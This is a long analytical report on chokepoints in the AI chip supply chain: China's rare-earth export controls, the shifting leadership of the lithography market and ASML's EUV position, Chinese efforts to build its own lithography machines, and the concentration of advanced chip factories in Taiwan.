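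The researchers collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths, then used a language model to pick out those for saving or replacing rare earths and assign each to an industry. They also used the exports of the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. Their difference-in-differences analysis compares changes after 2010 in more exposed and less exposed industries. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did before 2010.

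Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 per cent more patents of this kind after 2010. Its annual export growth also rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to less exposed industries, which adds up to about 3 per cent over eight years. This gain was modest, but it came even though the restrictions had made one of these industries' inputs at least ten times more expensive. Europe and Japan had the clearest export gains. The American estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

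The electric car boom might instead explain the surge in patents, since it raised demand for magnets in the same years. The researchers controlled for demand, subsidies and total patenting. They also note that the surge faded after 2015, when China lifted the restrictions, even though the market for electric cars kept growing. Some companies mentioned rare-earth prices in their patents. Daesung Electric, a South Korean company, for example, cited the recent rise in rare-earth costs when it patented a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnets.

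The comparison with China is less certain. Alfaro and colleagues found no clear increase in Chinese patenting, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one elsewhere. When they compared each industry directly with its Chinese counterpart, they found a significant difference for the non-Chinese countries as a group, and for Europe and Japan, but not for the United States alone.

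The study also cannot show that the restrictions helped the importing countries overall, because it compares industries with one another. The researchers built a model of world trade to address that question. In the model, if technology is fixed, China gains a great deal from restricting exports and other countries lose considerably. If companies can innovate, other countries avoid almost all of the loss and China keeps only a modest gain. The model treats China as the only supplier, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

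China kept its rare earth quotas for nearly five years, although one would expect a government in its position to restrict supplies briefly and relax before customers finished redesigning their products to use less of the restricted input. Such a government has the most leverage at the start, and the restriction gives its customers a reason to reduce that leverage.

### The controls of 2025 and the list of July 2026

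China did little to restrict rare earths for a decade after 2015. In April 2025, in response to Donald Trump's new tariffs, it began to require licences to export several of the heavier rare earths and magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider export rules. According to Kalwasiński and Bogusz's *A blow dealt to Europe's defence*, from 1 December a company anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. China would generally have refused licences for defence companies and decided case by case on inputs for advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's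 rare-earth export controls*, ASML's finance chief said the company could absorb a temporary disruption because of its planning and long production cycles. Before the rules took effect, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and China suspended them for a year. The April licensing requirements stayed in force.

In 2026 China turned to restricting exports to individual foreign organizations. Chinese companies may not sell the listed organizations dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, and China counts rare earths among these. Foreigners may not pass on Chinese dual-use goods to them either, which rules out buying through a distributor. In April China listed seven European entities over military supplies to Taiwan. In June it listed ten American ones, including MP Materials, which now runs Mountain Pass, and USA Rare Earth, which are both trying to build a supply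 chain outside China. On 24 July it added 14 European entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, a Polish university and a French chip laboratory.

China said it listed the EU entities because the EU had just sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong in its 21st package against Russia, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). Some Western reports gave dealings with Taiwan as the official reason, perhaps through confusion with the April list.

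One of the 14 was Sindlhauser Materials, a Bavarian company that makes precision parts and coatings for chipmaking. On 14 October Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Sindlhauser supplies ASML, depends almost entirely on Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals, and could close within months. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* relays Bloomberg's account. Under the proposed swap, the EU would lift its sanctions on one Chinese company, and China would then take Sindlhauser off its list.

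The South China Morning Post also reported the proposed exchange in October, again from unnamed sources, and identified the Chinese company as Yusha Group, a textile maker from Hubei. The Taiwanese outlet UDN describes that report in *歐盟中國制裁企業「一換一」 艾司摩爾供應商有望解除管制*. The EU removed Yusha on 26 November, weeks after the newspaper had named it, which is good evidence that the talks took place and that Sindlhauser was the reason.

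It is less clear whether the EU got what it wanted. China's commerce ministry welcomed the removal and said it was reviewing applications from unnamed European companies, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). By early December it had announced no decision on Sindlhauser. China had won a concession on one textile company, but by then the EU had already proposed a 22nd package of sanctions against Russia.

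Other companies on the same list suffered much less. Rheinmetall told S&P Global that stocks, other suppliers and early redesigns had kept the impact minor, although an arms maker has good reason to reassure its investors. Vigo Photonics, a Polish maker of infrared detectors, bought indium phosphide wafers from China for a business line that brought in 8.8 per cent of its revenue. About half of that line depended on the wafers, so the ban put roughly 4 per cent of the company's revenue at risk. The same rule hurt the three companies to different degrees, depending on how much of their business needed Chinese inputs and how quickly they could replace them.

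A forecaster could hardly have identified Sindlhauser in advance from public information, but Chinese officials apparently could, because they ask foreign customers on licence forms to name the buyers, explain what the material is for and show what the finished product looks like, including in photographs. The Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua, also relaying Bloomberg, reports in *ЄС готовий зняти санкції з китайського партнера РФ заради порятунку постачальника ASML* that the German government had no comparable information about its own companies. The Sprouts argued that leaders act on their surroundings as they perceive them, and since April 2025 China has had a more detailed view of Europe's dependence than Europe has.

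### Why the hold outlasted the forecasts

China kept its leverage over rare earths, though many observers in 2010 and 2011 expected its position to weaken. The metals trader Tim Worstall argued in *Foreign Policy* in September 2010 that rare earths were common enough for other countries to open mines and end the monopoly. In 2011 Goldman Sachs forecast that the shortage would become a surplus by 2013. They were right that prices would fall and that other countries would mine more.

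The main mistake was to treat the deposits, rather than refining, as the bottleneck. Opening a mine elsewhere did little to reduce dependence on China if the ore still went there for refining. Much of Mountain Pass's output did so after the mine reopened in 2018. Shenghe, a Chinese rare-earth company, also held a minority stake in the mine.

Refineries took longer to build than the shortage lasted. Lynas got approval for its Malaysian plant in 2007 and began production there in 2013, when prices were well below their peak. Molycorp, the American owner of Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015, the year China lifted its quotas. Investors had funded these companies when prices were high, but the companies then had to sell at prices that Chinese producers could accept.

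Innovation abroad probably made this worse. Alfaro and colleagues attribute the fall in prices mainly to the end of Chinese restrictions, but also to lower demand from companies that had learned to use less. Using less reduced the damage a cut-off could do to car makers and electronics companies, but it also left new refineries with fewer customers, which helped China remain the main supplier.

The Chinese government also worked to keep its hold on rare earths. Its October 2025 rules covered the technology for producing rare earths as well as the metals. It also listed MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, cutting off two of the companies most likely to compete. The Polish research institute OSW concludes that Beijing is hindering the development of alternative supply chains.

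As with gallium, China's market share did not predict when it would restrict supplies. China had a near-monopoly on refining from 2011 to 2024 but, apart from its existing quotas, rarely used that position for political ends. Each cut-off since then followed an action by another government, such as American tariffs, Takaichi's remark on Taiwan or European sanctions.

Further cut-offs should in principle give buyers a lasting incentive to pay for refineries outside China. But some European officials fear that the exchange over Sindlhauser will weaken that incentive, because companies that expect their governments to negotiate their supplies back have less reason to look for new suppliers. The end of China's export quotas in 2015 removed the same incentive.

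## Chipmaking lithography, from American to Japanese to Dutch suppliers

China has kept its hold on rare-earth refining despite forecasts that it would weaken. Leading lithography suppliers, by contrast, have twice looked secure and then lost their lead within about a decade. American firms led the market in 1980 and Japanese firms in 1995. The Dutch firm ASML now has about 90% of the market and is the only maker of EUV machines. Most forecasts about AI chips therefore treat its position as fixed, though China is trying to end its dominance.

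### Market shares since 1982

The table gives each company's percentage of the world lithography market. The figures for 1982 and 1989 come from Pieczulewski's *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (1995), and those for 1995 to 2002 come from Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*. The 2011 figures, from Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?*, count machines shipped. The latest figures are estimates from VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). These sources define the market differently, so the order of the companies is more reliable than the exact percentages.

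| Year | Perkin-Elmer, later SVG (US) | GCA (US) | Nikon (Japan) | Canon (Japan) | ASML (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 33 | 10 | 14 | 16 | not yet founded |
| 1989 | 6 | 9 | 38 | 24 | 9 |
| 1995 | – | – | 45 | 29 | 14 |
| 2000 | 7 | – | 36 | 21 | 30 |
| 2002, first half | – | – | 31 | 20 | 45 |
| 2011 | – | – | 28 | 15 | 57 |
| About 2024 | – | – | about 10 with Canon | (with Nikon) | about 90 |

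American firms' sales fell from $240 million in 1982 to $215 million in 1989, while the market nearly tripled. Japanese firms took most of the growth.

### How American firms lost their lead

Perkin-Elmer had itself displaced an earlier American leader, Cobilt. In 1973 Perkin-Elmer introduced the Micralign, which projected the circuit pattern onto the wafer through mirrors, while older machines held the pattern against the silicon or just above it. The Micralign seemed nearly impossible at the time, according to Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*. Cobilt tried to build a similar machine, and a former employee quoted in SemiWiki calls the attempt "a very big failure".

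The stepper came next. It prints one small area of the wafer, then moves to the next and repeats. Steppers were slower than the Micralign but printed finer patterns, and in 1980 GCA had 90 per cent of the market for them.

GCA lost this lead first in Japan. A former GCA executive recalled that by 1980 Japanese chipmakers found its stepper slow, unreliable and hard to operate, and wanted machines that met their own standards. GCA thought a machine good enough for American customers should be good enough for Japanese ones. Nikon took a GCA stepper apart, built a poor copy and placed it beside GCA's machines in a customer's factory, where engineers improved it over three or four years. Nikon also made its own lenses, while GCA had to buy them. By 1984 Nikon had 60 per cent of the Japanese stepper market and GCA had 30 per cent. The Japanese chipmakers GCA had neglected were also its fastest-growing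 customers, because they were taking over the world market for memory chips.

The Japanese government helped Nikon and Canon, though less than American politicians believed. From 1976, a four-year research consortium of five chipmakers spent about $72 million a year, roughly half of it public money, while Texas Instruments alone spent $96 million on research in 1977. The consortium did not include Nikon or Canon, but it ordered prototypes from both. Its order covered at most a quarter of Canon's development costs. Pieczulewski argues that the consortium's specifications helped the two companies more than its money, because they showed what five large customers wanted.

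A forecaster working from a list of suppliers in 1980 would almost certainly have predicted that American companies would keep their lead. They had nearly 90 per cent of the market in the late 1970s, and even the Japanese consortium spent between a quarter and a third of its money on American equipment. Some evidence suggested otherwise, such as Nikon's skill with lenses and its customers' complaints about GCA, but it concerned buyers and possible entrants, which a list of suppliers leaves out. The United States later gave GCA public support and set up its own research consortium, Sematech, but GCA closed in 1993.

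### What a forecaster would have expected in 1995

Nikon and Canon had nearly three-quarters of the market in 1995. Pieczulewski, writing that year, thought chipmakers might soon have to replace light with X-rays or electron beams, and that Nikon and Canon would then need new skills or lose their position to American companies or, as a long shot, to Korean ones. He was right that the leaders were vulnerable. He listed ASML among the four firms able to supply the most advanced machines, but didn't mention it as a possible successor. He also repeated a rule of thumb that a supplier needed a fifth of the market to survive in the long run, and ASML had only 14 per cent.

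Counting past changes of leader would have helped more. By 1995 the lead had changed twice in 22 years, from Cobilt to Perkin-Elmer and then to Nikon, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more change within ten years was 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 per cent. Nikon lost the lead in 2002, though the calculation could not have identified the new leader.

Chuma and Aoshima visited Nikon, Canon and ASML in 2000 and 2001 to find out why Japan had fallen behind. They put more weight on the exchange of information than on ASML's practice of buying in major units and assembling them like modules, which many people in the industry credited. Japanese chipmakers told Nikon and Canon about their production processes only when something went seriously wrong, while European and American chipmakers were more open. ASML also worked closely with IMEC, a Belgian research institute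 with no Japanese equivalent, where chipmakers and makers of light-sensitive chemicals tested its machines together. The researchers doubted the modular explanation because ASML's machines took about as long to deliver as its rivals' and needed the same painstaking adjustment. Their conclusions come largely from interviews held after ASML had gained ground, so hindsight may have influenced them.

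Sales of the newest machines showed ASML catching up with Nikon before total market share did. In 1999 Nikon still led ASML in total share, 35 per cent to 29 per cent. But in scanners, a new type of machine that sweeps light across each area of the wafer, ASML sold 109 of the main model class and Nikon 107, according to Semiconductor Digest.

ASML then made a good bet on water. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

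R = k₁λ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Most of the industry planned to shorten the wavelength from 193 to 157 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). In 2002 Burn Lin, an engineer at TSMC, proposed keeping 193 nm light and putting water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a larger NA. With k₁ at 0.3, raising NA from 0.93 to 1.35 narrows the line from 62 to 43 nm. ASML shipped its first machine of this kind, called immersion DUV, in 2004.

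### Who could use American EUV research

EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm, so with an NA of 0.33 and the same k₁, the formula gives a line width of 12 nm. The idea of using it was unpopular at first. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, told a conference that he had formed an image with EUV light, and his audience seemed unwilling to believe him. American government reviewers rejected a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories because they thought chips would never need such fine patterns.

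In 1997, after the Department of Energy had stopped funding its own EUV programme, Intel led several chipmakers in forming a consortium, EUV LLC. The consortium paid three national laboratories $250 million to continue the research in exchange for rights to the inventions. Semiconductor Digest reported that at its launch the consortium had not yet said who would turn the research into a production machine. Nikon and Canon led the lithography market, but the contract required the research to benefit American manufacturing, and the government would not let the consortium license the technology to Japanese toolmakers.

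Intel pushed for ASML to be admitted, and it joined in 1999 over the objections of some American officials. According to VerWey, ASML promised in return to set up an American factory comparable in scale to its Dutch one, buy 55 per cent of the components in its EUV machines from American suppliers, and give access to the results of its European research programme. In 2001 the United States also let ASML buy SVG, the last American lithography company.

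The licensing decision was only part of the reason that ASML won. Japan had its own EUV programme with government money, and Canon did not give up on EUV until 2009, nor Nikon until 2011. Both had spent years on rival methods, Canon on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams. ASML had also backed electron beams, as Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) noted, but dropped them in 2001, four years before Nikon did. When ASML ran short of cash in 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to invest about $6 billion in exchange for shares. Still, the former head of EUV LLC wrote that excluding Japanese suppliers had prevented strong competition in EUV. A forecaster could have anticipated this in 1997, when a reporter's first question at the launch was how the government would stop the research from helping Japanese toolmakers.

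### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

The leading supplier has changed three times in the 53 years since 1973. The calculation used above for 1995 therefore gives ASML a 44 per cent chance of losing its lead by 2036. Most analysts would put the chance much lower, because earlier leaders had rivals with similar machines. GCA had no strong rival in steppers in 1980, but Nikon could take a GCA stepper apart to study it. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, because the Dutch government has blocked exports there since 2019.

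EUV light is difficult to make. Inside the machine, lasers vaporise 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second, and the hot vapour gives off the light. ASML tried xenon before settling on tin. It made the light bright enough only after agreeing in 2012 to buy Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources, and it also needed lasers from the German company Trumpf.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so after about eleven reflections only 2 per cent (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. If each mirror reflected 65 per cent, less than 1 per cent would arrive, and the machine would take more than twice as long to expose each wafer. A manufacturer with slightly worse mirrors therefore has a much slower machine. Zeiss, the German optics company, makes all of ASML's EUV mirrors.

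ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of its EUV machine in-house. About 5,000 suppliers provide some 100,000 parts, and ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A chip factory also needs light-sensitive chemicals that work with EUV, which come mostly from Japan. Chinese producers supply less than 1 per cent of such chemicals even for the older DUV machines.

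Much of the remaining knowledge is not written down. A Canon engineer told Chuma and Aoshima that 90 per cent of what his team needed to solve problems came from rough rules learned by trial, and 10 per cent from theory. This makes staff valuable to a competitor. People who worked on China's EUV prototype told Reuters that building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

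### China's first route: exposing each layer several times

Chinese chipmakers can avoid EUV by making repeated passes with immersion DUV machines. A machine that can't print lines narrower than about 40 nm can print every second line, then shift slightly and print the lines between them. The Chinese foundry SMIC has made 7 nm chips this way since 2022. ("7 nm" is the name of a generation of chips, not a measurement.) ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV machines and 9 with EUV.

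Each additional exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last, and mistakes ruin chips. In December 2026 Hindustan Times reported industry estimates that about 40 per cent of the chips SMIC makes this way are usable, against the usual 80 per cent. If the 25 extra steps caused the whole difference, each would need to spoil only 2.7 per cent of the remaining good chips, because 0.973²⁵ is about one half. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the yield of SMIC's newer 5 nm process may be as low as 20 per cent, and its costs 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's.

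The institute also estimates that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC. Since they get half as many good chips from each wafer, they need 3 to 4 times as many machine hours per good chip.

China has bought many machines to make up for this. In December 2026 one estimate put its stock at 340 or more DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, from which the American Enterprise Institute calculated that they took close to 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped that year. Ball (2025) told Congress that every advanced AI chip and all the high-bandwidth memory made in China depend on ASML's immersion machines. Dutch rules allow some of these machines to go to Chinese factories that make older kinds of chips, but Ball said the buyers stockpile them or move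 them to advanced production lines.

Lithography probably doesn't limit China's output today. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the machines bought in 2024 could process several million 7 nm wafers a year. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, wants 1.6 million processors in 2026. If a wafer holds about 60 large processors and 40 per cent of them work, Huawei needs only about 67,000 wafers. Even if the institute's figure is several times too high, other steps must be holding production back. China also lacks high-bandwidth memory and some other chipmaking tools.

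### China's second route: its own machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese government project, with Huawei closely involved, had built an EUV prototype. It used parts from old ASML machines, from ASML's suppliers and from Nikon and Canon, some bought through intermediary companies. A team of about 100 recent graduates was taking components apart to learn how they worked. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

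Earlier claims about Chinese lithography give reason for caution. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) cites a 2025 report that Huawei was testing EUV components at Dongguan and could begin trial production of circuits in the second quarter of that year. The prototype had not reached that stage by December. In 2023, a shareholder in SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, announced online that the company had built a 28 nm DUV machine, but soon deleted the post.

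More recent evidence about components comes from Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, which UBS analysts studied in 2026. They put China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, fifteen years before it mass-produced EUV machines. News reports differ on how long UBS expects China to lag. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* extends the forecast to around 2030, while TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within the next ten years, or until around 2036.

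The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history as a base rate to estimate when China could produce 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines. It took 23 years from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 to TSMC's first production of 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015, when China made EUV an official goal, gives 2038, and counting from 2021, when work sped up, gives 2044. A second method matches China's 2025 prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production, which gives 2037 to 2039. Both methods rely on a single company's experience. China could go faster because it knows that tin works and xenon does not, or slower because its suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf.

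The table also includes a 2019 judgement from CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, the view of ASML's chief executive reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, and a prediction by Dylan Patel of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis.

| Forecaster and year | Chinese immersion DUV machines | Chinese EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
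| CSET, 2019 | Very unlikely to be competitive before about 2029 | Same |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | – | 10 to 15 years behind |
| Reuters' sources, 2025 | – | Working chips in 2028 (official goal) or 2030 |
| Patel, 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 7 nm production in volume, 2032–2038 | 5 nm production in volume, 2037–2044 |
| UBS, 2026 | Volume production, 2028–2031 | Unlikely this decade, or within ten years |

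Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. ASML's demonstration machine produced test chips in 2008, but customers did not sell products made with EUV until 2019. If China took as long, it could print working chips in 2030 and still not make them in volume until about 2041. ASML also missed its target dates by ten years. In the mid-2000s it was promising customers production-ready machines by 2009.

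China is closer to having its own immersion DUV machine. SMIC has been testing a 28 nm model from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, whose backers hope for mass production as early as 2027. A Tsinghua University group wants to avoid ASML's design by generating EUV light with a particle accelerator, and has reportedly received money for a test site. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns against assuming that China must follow the same technical steps as the West. An American start-up, xLight, is also developing an accelerator-based light source, though ASML says its own light source remains the better choice, according to Bits&Chips' *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*.

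### Nick Brown's forecast of near parity

In an October 2026 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Nick Brown, co-founder of the Washington think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, forecast how much China could produce with its existing lithography machines. He assumed that China will learn to make all its other chipmaking tools, leaving lithography as the only limit. He also assumed that China sends every immersion machine it has to its most advanced factories and makes only AI chips. Even then, he estimated, its output through 2035 would be about a tenth of American production.

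If China keeps importing about 90 immersion machines a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, Brown thinks it could come near parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within ten years, and might even reach it. American production would also have to level off while China's accelerates, and China would have to choose to put AI chips first.

These other assumptions matter a great deal. Ten years of imports at that rate would add 900 machines to the stock of about 340, making it 3.6 times as large. If the present stock can produce a tenth of American output, the larger one could produce a little over a third. To reach parity, China's output would still have to rise almost threefold relative to America's, for example through better yields or a slowdown in American production. This estimate is rough, because Brown made his own count of China's machines and newer models are faster.

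When the interviewer asked Brown for a probability of near parity, he gave none and objected to treating the question as whether or not China beats the United States, so his forecast is hard to score. He also favours a ban on these exports, but even his lower estimate, of a tenth, is generous to China, because China also needs its machines to make chips for phones and cars.

### Would a ban preserve the lead or shorten it?

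The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop most remaining sales of DUV machines to China. Much of the dispute over it concerns how China would respond. Supporters point out that the ban on EUV exports has worked so far. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has only 1 to 2 per cent of the chipmaking capacity of the United States and its partners. The institute also wants to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months.

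Opponents argue that a ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they lack. SMEE built a prototype of a 90 nm DUV machine in 2011 but has sold almost no 90 nm machines, because chipmakers could buy better ones from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic machine in its factory. SMIC began testing a machine from Yuliangsheng after export controls cut it off from new ASML immersion machines.

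Other Chinese toolmakers have already benefited. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that a new state investment fund prioritized such tools after American controls tightened. An article in American Affairs (2026) concludes that China's ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has begun.

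This evidence is weaker for lithography than for other tools. The AI Futures Project attributes the increased sales to etching, deposition and cleaning equipment, and Chinese lithography companies have yet to match that increase. China also wanted its own lithography machines well before the controls. SMEE was founded in 2002, and the government made EUV a goal four years before the Dutch ban. The controls still probably brought the effort more money and more willing customers. After 2010, rare-earth buyers similarly patented more ways to use less of the metals, but the effect was modest and took years.

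A ban that led China to make its own machines a few years sooner would not necessarily leave it with more machines overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete ban from 2027 brings the first usable Chinese immersion machines forward from 2035 to 2032, and that China then makes 50 a year. By the start of 2036 it would have made 200. Without the ban it would have imported 810, at 90 a year, and made 50 of its own, for a total of 860. To have more machines by then under the ban, China would have to make more than 215 a year, about 1.7 times the number of immersion machines ASML shipped worldwide in 2024.

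The calculation depends on ASML's allies enforcing the ban for nine years and on ASML staying ahead. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which helps pay for its research. A ban on servicing could also help Chinese engineers learn. A pseudonymous lithography expert quoted in Hindustan Times thinks a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, would probably take over ASML's machines, hire its local staff and study the data.

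It may be clear within two or three years which side is closer to the truth. Yuliangsheng's 2027 target for mass production is five years before the AI Futures Project's earliest date, but Yuliangsheng's machine is a 28 nm model and the forecast is for 7 nm production. If SMIC uses Chinese machines to make 7 nm chips in large numbers by 2029, the base rate from ASML's history will have been much too slow. The number of Chinese machines SMIC runs on its production lines would be far better evidence than announcements of new prototypes.

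## Taiwan's advanced chip factories

TSMC is ASML's biggest customer for EUV machines, and it runs nearly all of them in Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese mainland. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's location is fixed but its chip industry can change, though forecasters often treat both as fixed. Taiwan's government started the industry in the 1970s, and TSMC overtook Intel as the maker of the most advanced chips only around 2018.

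### How the factories came to Taiwan

Taiwan had almost no chip industry when its government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973. The institute licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA and trained engineers to run it. In 1987 the government put about $100 million into TSMC, a new company spun out of the institute and run by Morris Chang, who had made his career at Texas Instruments.

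Chang's plan depended on a recent change in chip design. Through the 1970s, engineers drew each layout by hand to suit one company's factory, and no other factory could use it. In 1979, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published simplified design rules that worked for any factory, and over the next decade design software made it possible to send a chip design as a file to any compatible factory. Factories were also becoming too expensive for most companies. In *The Geography of Compute*, rootnodes argues that a split between designers and manufacturers had become inevitable. TSMC offered to make other companies' chips and keep their secrets.

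Even if the split was inevitable, nothing about it favoured Taiwan. In 1990 the United States still had about 37 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity, and for the next 25 years Intel made the most advanced chips, mostly in America. Then Intel fell years behind with its 10 nm process, which rootnodes partly blames on Intel's reluctance to invest early in EUV machines. A forecaster in 1990 could have named Taiwan as a place where China might fight, but had no reason to connect that with the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan has held its technological lead for about eight years, which is less time than Nikon led lithography before losing its lead.

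### Why the newest processes stay there

TSMC can buy the same machines for a fab anywhere. The knowledge of how to run them is harder to move. A new process ruins many chips at first, and engineers find the causes one by one as they process more wafers. The simplest model of the result is

Y = e^(−AD),

where Y is the share of chips that work (the yield), A is the area of a chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

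Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fab in Taiwan has reduced its defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, while a new fab abroad still has 0.2. For a phone processor of one square centimetre, the yield is 90 per cent in Taiwan and 82 per cent abroad. For an AI processor of eight square centimetres, it is 45 per cent in Taiwan and 20 per cent abroad, so the new fab needs more than twice as many wafers for the same output. Designers can save some defective chips by switching off the faulty parts, but AI processors are still the hardest products to make in a fab that has not yet brought its defects down.

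Taiwan has both the wafer production and the engineers needed to learn from it. TSMC's main sites are within about two hours of each other by train, so engineers who fix a fault at one can reach another the same day. The companies that service the machines and supply the chemicals also keep staff nearby so they can respond quickly. Taiwan's government has an interest in keeping the best processes at home, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus* notes that Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign fabs may be.

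These advantages matter much less once a process is mature. TSMC sent hundreds of experienced staff to its first fab in Arizona, and in October 2024 one of its executives said that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. By then TSMC had been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years. The Arizona fab now contributes to profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

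### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity run from 66 to 92 per cent, mainly because they are calculated differently. SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, used to put Taiwan at 92 per cent of capacity for chips below 10 nm and South Korea at 8 per cent. For 2022 the figures were 69 and 31 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. South Korea did not build nearly enough in three years to explain that change, so most of it probably comes from a different way of counting. The research firm TrendForce put Taiwan at 66 per cent in 2024, but it includes everything from 16 nm down, which brings in many older fabs.

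Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, from December 2026, says that TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of leading-edge chips and nearly all its 2 nm chips in Taiwan. TSMC is not always first to market. Intel and Samsung both released 2 nm-class devices in the first quarter of 2026, when the first one made by TSMC was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's advantage is that it can make such chips in very large numbers.

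### Forecasts of relocation

In 2024 SIA and the Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States' share of the world's chip capacity below 10 nm would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2032. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) also forecasts that the country will attract $646 billion of investment in fabs between 2024 and 2032, second only to Taiwan. The table compares these forecasts with several by TrendForce, as given in Taipei Times (2023), Semiconductor Digest, TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024), I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* and SemiMedia.

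| Forecast | Chips counted | Taiwan's share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May 2023 | Advanced | 80% falling to 66% in 2026 | – |
| TrendForce, December 2023 | 16 nm and finer | 68% in 2023, 60% in 2027 | 12% in 2023 |
| TrendForce, May 2024 | 16 nm and finer | 66% in 2024, 55% in 2027 | 10% in 2024 |
| SIA and Boston Consulting Group, 2024 | Below 10 nm | 69% in 2022, 47% in 2032 | 0% in 2022, 28% in 2032 |
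| TrendForce, 2025 | Advanced | 71% in 2021, 58% in 2030 | Over 20% in 2030 |
| TrendForce, later estimate | Advanced | – | About 28% in 2030 |

TrendForce expected Taiwan's share to fall to 55 per cent by 2027, but a year later it expected the share to still be 58 per cent in 2030. Forecasters agree that Taiwan's share will fall, but they keep pushing back the decline, partly because TSMC is also expanding at home. Of its nearly 20 fabs in progress, 13 are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad, so about 70 per cent of its new plants, including those for packaging, will be in Taiwan.

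TSMC's construction in the United States has grown far beyond the original plans. The company announced a $12 billion project in Arizona in 2020. In July 2026 it added $100 billion for at least four more fabs, which brought its American commitment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The plan now includes 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December (IBTimes UK, *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*).

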